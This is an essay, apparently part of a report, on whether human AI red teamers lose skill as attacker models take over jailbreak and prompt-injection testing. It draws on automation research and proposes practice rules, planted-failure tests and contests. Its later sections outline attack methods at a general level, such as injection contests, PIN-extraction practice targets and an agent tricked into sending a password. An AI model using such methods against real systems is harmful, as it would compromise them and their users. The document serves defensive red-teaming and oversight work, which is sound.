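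The evidence for the lumberjack effect comes mainly from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down. Workload (−0.24) and situation awareness (−0.29) also tended to fall as automation increased.

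The benefit of automation during normal operation is well supported, but the harm after a breakdown is less certain. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured that harm. In five, more automation made people worse at taking over, and the other four found little or no harm. The average effect was statistically significant in a one-sided test for harm (*p* = 0.03), but a two-sided test would have given a *p*-value of about 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

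The meta-analysis also found that performance after a breakdown suffered much more when a machine went from providing information to choosing what to do. For experiments that included this change, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though that figure seems to come from only two experiments. Choosing an action plausibly keeps people involved in a way that reading a summary doesn't, but two experiments are too few to tell how much this matters.

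Some results do not fit the usual pattern. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment by Endsley and Kaber on a task that changed as people worked. In the meta-analysis, their data show almost no relation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure. Situation awareness and workload both rose with more automation, though both usually fall.

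Most of the 18 experiments also used students. Jamieson and Skraaning tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full nuclear power plant simulator, and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) that the predicted pattern did not appear. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study hadn't properly tested the lumberjack effect. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so it is risky to use laboratory data to predict how people will perform in them.

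The nuclear study seriously challenges the theory because it tested the kind of people the theory is supposed to apply to. But failing to find an effect in one simulator doesn't show that there is none, especially if operators never had to cope with the kind of failure the theory describes. The safest reading is that automation can put people out of the loop, and that training, teamwork and good displays may prevent this in some workplaces.

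Research on driving shows why results vary. Automation frees some of a driver's attention, which the driver can use to study the road or to look at a phone. Awareness gets worse when drivers turn to other tasks. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings from cars that still require supervision. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, while others did not. How supervisors use their spare attention may matter as much as how much of the task is automated.

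### Skill that experienced people may lose

Skill loss has been studied most in pilots. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and reduced the automation they could use. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, if a little rusty. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

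Margondai and colleagues call aviation the best-established template for how automation affects skill. It is plausible that pilots' physical flying skills last, since other physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, also last a long time. But researchers tested a small group of pilots in a simulator after years of automated flying, so they could not measure how well the same pilots had performed before. Some of the errors may reflect wandering attention during the session rather than lost ability.

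A larger 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann suggests that manual flying skills do depend on practice. According to Gan and Gan, the researchers tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precise landing approach flown by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. A 2010 simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues also linked manual handling to recent flying experience.

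The two findings can both be true. A pilot can keep enough hand skill to fly safely while losing some of the precision that shows in a demanding landing. The 2016 study is stronger evidence than the 2014 study on the effect of practice because it is much larger and compares pilots with different amounts of practice. It still can't establish cause, since pilots with little recent practice may differ in other ways, such as the aircraft and routes they fly.

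It is also unclear how much practice pilots have lost. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, citing an increase in manual handling errors. In 2016 government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

Medicine provides the most direct measurement of unaided performance before and after people began working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, at four centres in Poland where 19 experienced endoscopists began using an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the system before and after its introduction. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

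The detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations to 22.4% in 648. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop of six percentage points, which has a margin of error of about four and a half points. The AI was switched off in both sets of examinations, so the fall can't be due to the machine missing growths.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Critics, whose published objections Margondai and colleagues summarise, point out that the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. They also point out that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do much of the searching. Two related measures, the number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which critics say is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

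The last objection isn't decisive, because a study of this size could easily miss a moderate fall in those other measures. The difference between the patients is a bigger problem, since older patients have more adenomas and a modest change in who was examined could explain part of the drop. An experiment would have assigned some doctors to use AI and others to continue without it, then compared how both groups did unaided.

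A randomised trial of the same type of AI, published in 2023, also gives reason to doubt the dependence explanation, because it found no improvement in detection. Doctors could still come to rely on an aid that doesn't help them, but the result makes it less clear that the AI was doing work they had stopped doing.

Even if AI caused the whole fall in detection, the doctors might not have lost any skill. The researchers compared periods of about three months before and after AI was introduced, which is a short time for experienced doctors to lose the ability to recognize an adenoma. They may instead have become used to a screen that highlighted growths and searched less thoroughly when it was off. That problem of attention could disappear after a few weeks without the system. Budzyń and colleagues' result is a good reason to monitor unaided performance wherever AI becomes routine, but it is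 only moderate evidence that AI caused people's performance to decline and weak evidence that they lost a skill.

### Skill that beginners may never gain

Beginners who start with AI have no existing skill to lose. Randomised experiments are much easier to run on beginners than on experts, so studies of learning have stronger designs than studies of skill loss.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave software developers up to 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, a Python programming library they had never used. Anthropic's account of the study describes 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. One group could ask an AI assistant that was able to produce the correct code, and the other worked without AI. Both groups then took a quiz without help.

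The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying because people who supervise AI-written code need that skill. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

One likely reason is that people working without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them, and some of those mistakes involved the concepts the quiz tested. The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant.

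| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
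| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the other three averaged about 69%, slightly above the average for people working without AI. This suggests that people who use AI to understand a task may learn about as much as those who work without it. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able. The average for each group is also very uncertain, because groups had as few as two people.

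The main comparison is good evidence that access to AI can reduce what people learn from a new task, because access was randomly assigned. How long the effect lasts is unknown, since participants took the quiz right after coding. Sean Goedecke, a software developer, warned in *How does AI impact skill formation?* against treating the study as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. The study doesn't show that experienced programmers forget how to program, and its estimate of the effect is rough because it had only 52 participants.

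*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports similar results from a larger set of experiments, with 1,222 participants. AI help improved people's immediate performance but made them perform worse when they later worked without it. The harm was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations, and was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. The experiments support the average loss well, but the difference between solutions and hints is less certain because participants again chose for themselves which to ask for.

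Not every experiment finds a loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues, in which 117 people wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays, but the study detected no difference between groups in how much people learned or could apply elsewhere. A study of this size could miss a small effect in either direction. The ChatGPT users also monitored their own work less, which Fan and colleagues called metacognitive laziness.

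Surveys of working programmers give mixed evidence on how much practice they still get. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers compared programming with and without AI. They said that with AI they less often stepped through code with a debugging tool, concentrated deeply or felt in control of the design, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. Yet they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. If that is accurate, AI has changed how programmers deal with errors but not how often, though people can be poor judges of how their habits have changed.

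Studies that follow AI users over time are rare. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. By the end, nearly all used AI daily, and they had become less confident that they could check its answers to hard problems. The study can't show that using AI caused the change, because each survey had 21 to 36 people, some of them new, and there was no group without AI. Lower confidence could be an improvement if people had earlier trusted the answers too much.

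### People who learn from stronger machines

Access to a machine sometimes makes people better at working without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 2026 experiment in which Contractor and Reyes supervised 211 people to prevent cheating. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to produce text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

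This experiment used random assignment, so its design is as strong as that of Shen and Tamkin's, and its sample is four times as large. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks, and in both, people who asked for explanations did better than those who handed over the work. Together they rule out a general claim that AI help prevents learning.

Earlier technologies also give reasons to be cautious about predicting decline. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Another review, of more than 400,000 older adults, found less cognitive impairment among those who used digital technology. The classroom studies are the better guide, because older people in good mental health may be more likely to use a computer. However, a study that followed people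 for three years found that spatial memory declined more steeply in those who relied more on satellite navigation.

Calculators may be a poor comparison for generative AI, because a student with a calculator still has to decide which calculation to do, whereas an AI model can work out the whole answer. Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether this difference will lead to more loss of skill.

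Go is the clearest case of experts improving after a machine overtook them. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, and players soon had strong programs to study. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves with no known precedent in the same position, and these new moves became better.

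The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so it can't prove that studying the programs caused the improvement. But the long flat period and the timing of the rise make other explanations less likely. Some of the gain may come from memorising the openings the programs play most often, and a program that rates moves will tend to give higher ratings to players who have learned to play like it.

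Go professionals also use machines very differently from most supervisors. They study a program's moves between games, then choose their own moves against an opponent who is trying to beat them. They get better examples and quicker feedback without losing practice. A pilot supervising an autopilot may watch thousands of hours of excellent flying, but has far fewer chances to fly and discover their own mistakes.

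## Whether red teamers would lose their skill, and how the work can be shared

No published study seems to have measured how well red teamers work unaided after their team has adopted an attacker model. Nor does any seem to have measured this for penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission and now share that work with AI agents. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, warn that such agents could erode testers' skill and take away the work beginners train on. They base this warning on medicine and Bainbridge's paper, not on tests of penetration testers.

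In the closest study, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to 41 of the 95 contestants in a 24-hour university capture-the-flag contest and analysed 2,299 chat messages. Teams in these hacking contests solve security puzzles and submit a hidden string as proof. Many contestants had planned to work alongside the assistant, but under pressure their teams increasingly handed it whole tasks. Some novices repeated a request until an answer worked. Others with little or no experience used the assistant to learn what they were missing, then solved challenges they couldn't have solved otherwise. The contest shows how readily people hand over work when they are in a hurry. It can't show whether they lost or gained skill, because nobody tested them later without the assistant.

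Contest results used to give a rough public record of how skilled people were without AI, but AI has made them much harder to interpret. The best autonomous agent that Tang and colleagues tried on the same challenges came second overall and cost about $96 in model fees. In *ritsec 2026*, a contest organiser reports that friends nearly all agreed that nobody could place well in a recent qualifying round without some help from AI. A competitor's essay, *the ctf scene is dead*, argues that public scoreboards no longer reflect human growth and recommends practice labs to beginners instead. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) proposes that players voluntarily let contest platforms record their use of AI. Until such records exist, any argument about whether red teamers would lose their skill has to rest on how closely their work resembles the jobs that researchers have studied.

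### How far the older findings carry over

Of the problems seen in aviation, those of attention are the most likely to carry over to red teaming. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and failures are becoming rare in red teaming too. Wallace and colleagues reported that fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts in the contest scenarios succeeded against GPT-5.6. Supervisors also depend on a judge model's flags, much as pilots depend on an alert. Neither effect has much to do with aircraft, so there is little reason to expect red teamers to avoid either.

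New red teamers could once learn by writing simple attacks and trying variations, but attacker models took over that work first. Beginners may also have fewer chances to learn in the wider security industry. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, reports that organisations are hiring experienced people instead of developing juniors, and that only 24% offer well-defined career paths. In a survey reported by SC Media, 39% of respondents said AI had significantly or moderately affected the size of their security team, though this can mean frozen hiring as well as layoffs. Neither figure is about AI red teamers, and employers have other reasons to avoid training people. Still, randomised experiments have found that beginners can learn less when AI does a task for them, and beginners who are never given the task will presumably learn even less.

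Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review which found that unused cognitive skills fade faster than unused physical ones. Attacking a language model is almost entirely cognitive, so the finding that pilots keep their hand skills is a poor guide to how long red teamers would keep theirs.

Other differences make red teaming safer to automate than flying. A pilot may have seconds to take over, while a red teaming supervisor can usually rerun an attack, ask a colleague and decide the next day. The out-of-the-loop problem should therefore be small, except during a live incident or just before a release deadline.

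Red teamers can also learn from an attacker model's logs, much more easily than a pilot can learn by watching an autopilot. A log shows each attempt, the target's response and the next attempt. Go professionals improved after they began studying superhuman programs, and logs give red teamers similar material. But the Go players also kept playing their own games, whereas a supervisor who only reads logs doesn't test their own ideas and so never finds out which would have failed.

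Much of what a red teamer knows goes out of date whether or not they practise. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, the attack that imitates a target's reasoning succeeded nearly every time on GPT-5.1 but seldom on GPT-5.6. The U.S. Army's *Learning How to Try Harder* says the specific hacking skills taught in its courses are often already obsolete, and favours contests because they teach people how to learn. The same probably holds for red teaming. The lasting skill is the ability to form a guess about a model, test it and change course. A red teamer who stops for a year loses less than a pilot would, since many of the old tricks would have stopped working anyway, but practice on old models won't bring the skill back.

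Experienced red teamers will therefore probably become less alert and somewhat rusty, but they could recover with a few weeks or months of work on current models. The bigger risk is that no new red teamers will replace them.

### Which tasks need a practising attacker

Most of a supervisor's jobs rely on knowledge that people can get without attacking anything. The ratings below are untested judgements.

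| Supervisory task | What it mainly requires | Need for attacking practice |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which harms to test | Knowledge of the product, its users and its possible victims | Low |
| Setting budgets and finding technical faults | Engineering and statistics | Low |
| Deciding whether a response is harmful | Subject knowledge and a clear policy | Low |
| Catching attacks that cheat | Knowledge of what a real intruder could reach | Medium |
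| Noticing that many attacks use one trick | Recognising a method behind different wording | Medium |
| Telling a robust target from a weak attacker model | A sense of what a good attacker would have tried | High |
| Inventing a method when the attacker model is stuck | Attacking | High |

Subject knowledge is becoming more important. OpenAI warned in 2024 that as models reason better about advanced subjects, people will need to know more to judge the risks of their outputs. A biologist who has never jailbroken a model can supply that knowledge. In Tang and colleagues' contest, eight of the ten highest scorers had attended no more than two earlier contests, and seven of those eight rated their knowledge of the subject as at least intermediate. This suggests that knowledge can make up for a lack of contest practice, though the contestants rated themselves and many had AI help.

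The two tasks rated high differ from the others because the log doesn't contain the evidence a supervisor needs. Only somebody who can think of an approach will notice that the attacker model never tried it. But a few practising attackers could review the runs that a larger group of engineers and subject experts manage, so a developer could keep the skill with much less effort than it first appears.

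### When letting the skill lapse is the better choice

Two economic models from 2026 treat human skill as something an organisation pays to maintain, and both sometimes recommend letting it go.

In the model by Gan and Gan, an organisation looks for errors with an automated checker, human skill and some basic tests, each of which adds independent evidence. Skill fades unless people practise or train, and new training takes time to help. The organisation foresees this and chooses the amount of practice that minimises the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. It still chooses less practice when its checker improves, so weak skills do not necessarily mean that it was complacent.

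Cutting practice is usually the right decision when judged by the model's measure of expected harm. Over a long period that includes outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. The organisation with the best checker does worse only during an outage, when it misses 41.3% of errors compared with 23.0% for the other. Guaranteeing that its staff could catch at least half of all errors during any outage would raise its costs by about 15%.

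A plan to retrain people after the checker fails doesn't provide the same protection. If staff keep a share *q* of their skill each period, and new training first helps *L* periods after the failure, the skill they need at the start is

starting skill = required skill / *q*^(*L* − 1).

Suppose red teamers lost 10% of their skill each quarter and a new one took a year to train. When its attacker model failed, the team would need 1.37 times the required skill (1/0.9³) to still have enough three quarters later. A team that started with exactly enough would have too little skill for the decisions it made in the second, third and fourth quarters.

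Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that decides how much of its work to route through a person. Its AI does the job better than the person but sometimes fails. Involving the person costs output now and builds skill for later. The share of work that keeps the person's skill steady is

*γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*),

where *π* is the chance that the AI fails, *φ* is how fast people learn and *γ* is how fast skill erodes. With the values from one of the paper's examples (*φ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.3), the person needs to be involved in 57% of the work when the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% of it when the AI fails 5% of the time. A more reliable machine thus makes the skill harder to keep, since it gives people fewer chances to work alone. It also makes the skill less valuable to the firm.

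A firm in this model trains each worker only up to a target level, starting with the least skilled because they are the cheapest to improve. The target falls as the AI becomes more reliable and eventually reaches zero. In the same example, the firm should let everyone's skill lapse if it expects the AI's failure rate to drop from 45% to about 10% or less. How well the AI performs when it works doesn't affect that choice.

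These percentages come from assumed values, and neither model was fitted to workplace data. The direction of the results is still plausible, and it suggests what developers will do unless someone asks them to do otherwise. There are three reasons to think developers would keep too little red-teaming skill.

One reason a developer may keep too little red-teaming skill is that it doesn't bear all the harm its models cause. In an example by Gan and Gan, an organisation that bore only 30% of the harm kept so little skill that its staff caught 23% of errors when the checker first failed. They would have caught 50% if the organisation had borne all the harm.

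Red teaming also prepares for attackers who look for weak moments. The averages above hold only if errors are no more common during an outage than at other times, but Gan and Gan point out that a strategic attacker would strike when the checker fails.

The last limitation, and probably the most important, is that both models cover only failures that somebody has recognised. When an attacker model stops finding a kind of flaw, its success rate falls, which looks just like an improvement in the target. A developer needs some human skill to discover that the attacker has failed, but that use of skill has no value in those two models.

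When workers can leave, a firm may lose part of what it spends on training them. Singh and colleagues find that if workers don't care much about what a job will teach them, the firm invests less in their skill. If they care a lot, the firm may switch its investment to its most skilled workers to attract them. One firm may also train people while a rival hires from the same pool. None of these outcomes is good for beginners in a field as small as AI red teaming.

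It can still be sensible to let the skill lapse. Gan and Gan say that the human reserve can be small or zero if another check remains good enough, if the organisation can delay its decision or suspend the service, or if outside experts can arrive in time. A developer that can postpone a release until its attacker model works again needs few people in reserve. A small company with a low-risk product might do better to hire outside red teamers once a year than to keep its own in practice. The case for letting the skill lapse is weakest for a large developer whose model is already in public use, because attackers can act while it retrains its red teamers.

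### Dividing the attacks between people and models

Most organisations seem to want a mixture of human and automated testing. OODAloop's *ai decline confidence in autonomous penetration testing falls* describes a 2026 report in which the share of organisations willing to rely on AI for penetration testing fell from 29% to 9% in a year. Most preferred to keep people involved or to automate only non-critical tasks. The figures come from Cobalt, which sells penetration testing, but they are consistent with what AI developers say about their own plans.

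One way to share the work is for people to invent an attack and a model to vary it, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. People then keep the part of the job that attacker models may do worst, and it takes little human work, since one idea can start thousands of attempts. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) suggest something similar in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, as a way to make red teamers more proficient instead of merely faster. The evidence that GPT-Red works well from examples is Wallace and colleagues' own impression, and nobody has published a test of how the arrangement affects red teamers.

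If people invent attacks and leave the refining to an automated attacker, they could lose some of the skill they need to invent them, because people learn how a model reacts by refining attacks that almost work. A simple remedy would be for each inventor to get the attack working once by hand before handing it over, then read a sample of the variations the attacker produces.

In a second arrangement, a human team attacks the same target without seeing what the attacker model found. The team practises the whole job and isn't steered towards the methods the model uses most. It also produces an independent list, which is needed to estimate from the overlap how many attacks both sides missed. However, some of the work is duplicated. In the earlier example, 20 of the 40 failures that people found were already on the model's list. There is a strong statistical reason to keep the lists separate,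 but there is no field evidence on whether such teams keep their skills better.

The human team and the attacker model only have to work separately until both have finished. The team can then read the model's logs for failures the team missed, so the duplicated work also serves as training. Blind testing takes enough extra work that a developer might reserve it for major releases.

### A recent-practice rule

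Regular manual sessions are the most direct way to maintain a skill, and aviation requires them. Under the US regulation 14 CFR 121.439, an airline pilot may not serve on a type of aircraft unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in it in the preceding 90 days. Pilots can make them in an approved simulator, and a pilot who falls short has to requalify under supervision.

The rule for nuclear reactor operators is stricter. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed US operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Anyone who doesn't has to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a yearly operating test and practise specified emergencies.

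A red teaming version might require anyone who approves the results of an automated test to have attacked three scenarios by hand in the preceding 90 days, doing everything from choosing what to look for to judging the result. Instead of an aircraft type, the rule would specify a kind of target, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, and the models would have to be current. If each scenario took four hours, the rule would use 12 hours a quarter, or about 2.5% of a full-time job. For ten supervisors at $150 an hour, that would cost $18,000 a quarter. Requiring as many hours as the reactor rule would raise that to at least $84,000, which is still trivial for a developer that can train something like GPT-Red.

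The best support for such a rule is the finding that recent practice predicted how well 126 airline pilots flew a manual approach. It doesn't show that three attempts in 90 days is the right number for pilots, let alone for red teamers. The rule also counts attempts without measuring ability. Takeoffs and landings exercise hand skills, but the pilots tested in 2014 had more trouble deciding what to do next. A red teamer could meet the requirement by repeating a favourite attack three times. At least one of the three scenarios should therefore be unfamiliar, and a colleague should assess the work.

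### Testing supervisors with planted failures

A developer can check its supervisors by hiding known failures in the records they review. Gan and Gan recommend this where real errors are too rare to measure how well people detect them, and note that software testers already plant faults in programs. The planted cases could include a harmless answer that the judge model scored as a successful attack, or a real failure among the unflagged responses.

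Counting only the failures that supervisors catch would reward people who flag everything. Gan and Gan instead use a standard index from detection research,

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A supervisor who catches 80% of the planted failures but also flags 40% of the clean records scores 1.1. One who catches 60% and flags 5% scores 1.9, and is the better judge despite catching fewer. With 100 faulty and 100 clean records, the standard error is about 0.25. That is enough to tell someone who catches half the failures from someone who catches 90%, at the same rate of false alarms, but not to detect a slight decline from one quarter to the next.

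Planting failures may also improve supervisors' attention by making failures less rare. Under the formula for rare targets from visual search research, with the same signal strength of 3, a supervisor who minimises total errors would miss 79% of failures if one response in 1,000 contained one, but 30% if planted cases raised the share to 5%. At the higher share, the supervisor would also raise six or seven false alarms per 1,000 clean responses. Real supervisors won't follow the formula exactly, and the benefit disappears if they learn to recognise the planted cases.

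If a test shows that supervisors have become rusty, a developer can get some protection immediately by asking them to flag more cases. In Gan and Gan's example, the least practised staff catch 21.5% of errors if they are allowed to wrongly flag 5% of clean cases, and 50.6% if they are allowed to wrongly flag 20%. Red teams can tolerate the extra false alarms better than pilots can, because they have time to check them.

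Planted failures are easy to reuse, and their results are the clearest to measure of all these arrangements. But they preserve the ability to notice failures, not to invent attacks, and they cover only faults that somebody thought to plant. A harder version would test whether supervisors notice what is missing. For instance, the organiser could remove every long conversation from an attack log and see whether anyone asks about them.

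### Open contests

Developers can also pay for skill outside their own teams. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, a platform where people compete to break AI models. It opened with a contest in indirect prompt injection that offered $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes, and new scenarios were due each week until 2 November.

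The contest could help with the shortage of beginner tasks. The new Arena has easier challenges that stay open between competitions, certificates to show employers, and a route into paid testing for the best performers. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

Fredrikson also said that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models. When the Arena began in 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking AI agents takes more technical knowledge. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people engaged. He has a commercial interest in the Arena,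 though saying that the pool of attackers has shrunk does little to promote it.

At $150 an hour, $300,000 would buy 2,000 hours of paid red teaming. A contest with that much prize money will probably draw far more hours, because most contestants win nothing. It also spreads the cost of training among companies that would otherwise hope to hire people trained by a rival. Contestants broke every scenario in the competition that Nasr and colleagues analysed, which is good evidence that crowds find failures.

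The evidence that contests maintain a large skilled workforce is weaker. In an earlier Gray Swan contest, 50 people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a contest may keep only a few dozen people in serious practice. A developer's own supervisors get no practice unless they take part. AI could also make these contests less useful as training, as it has with capture-the-flag contests. The Arena's rules require a person to operate each agent under test and ban anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. This keeps somebody responsible, but that person may still have a model write the attacks. Sponsors who want to pay for human skill need at least one division in which contestants write their own attacks.

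### Practice without the harm

All of these arrangements except the planted tests have people writing attacks again, which brings back some of the exposure to harmful material that automation removed. Planted tests can also add to the harmful material people read. A developer therefore can't fully protect its red teamers from such material and also keep them fully practised in producing it.

Short, infrequent sessions would reduce the conflict between keeping red teamers in practice and limiting their exposure to harmful content. Red teamers in the survey by Zhang, Amores and colleagues spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, or about 195 hours a quarter. Three four-hour sessions a quarter would be about 6% of that. In Spence and DeMarco's survey of moderators, those who saw distressing material weekly or monthly were no more distressed than those who saw it less often. But the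 South Korean experiment found a sharp rise in distress after at most 45 minutes of provoking insults, so even rare sessions should be voluntary.

Much of the practice could use prompt injections that involve nothing upsetting. Getting an agent to send a fake password to the wrong address exercises most of the general skill: forming a guess about the target, reading its response, changing the attack and recognising when a checker has wrongly recorded a success. Direct injections are even closer to jailbreaks. In some of GPT-Red's training tasks, the target had to keep a PIN secret from the user. Trying to talk the model into revealing it lets a person practise persuasion without asking for anything harmful.

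Some skills would probably not transfer. Practice with PINs won't teach anyone how a harasser chooses words or how dangerous a half-complete answer about a weapon is. The two kinds of attack may also suit different people. Panfilov and colleagues found that models' success at jailbreaking correlated more strongly with their knowledge of social sciences than with their knowledge of science. The new Arena, by contrast, requires more technical skill than the contest the Melbourne lawyer once led. No study seems to have tested whether people who practise one kind of attack stay good at the other.

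A reasonable compromise would be to use harmless targets for most sessions and leave the harmful ones to a small group of volunteers, with limits on their exposure. New volunteers could start with mild material and move up gradually, as Zhang, Suh and colleagues propose for training. Once a year, the developer could give the volunteers and the other red teamers the same short jailbreak test. If those who had practised only on harmless targets did just as well, the developer could stop the harmful sessions.
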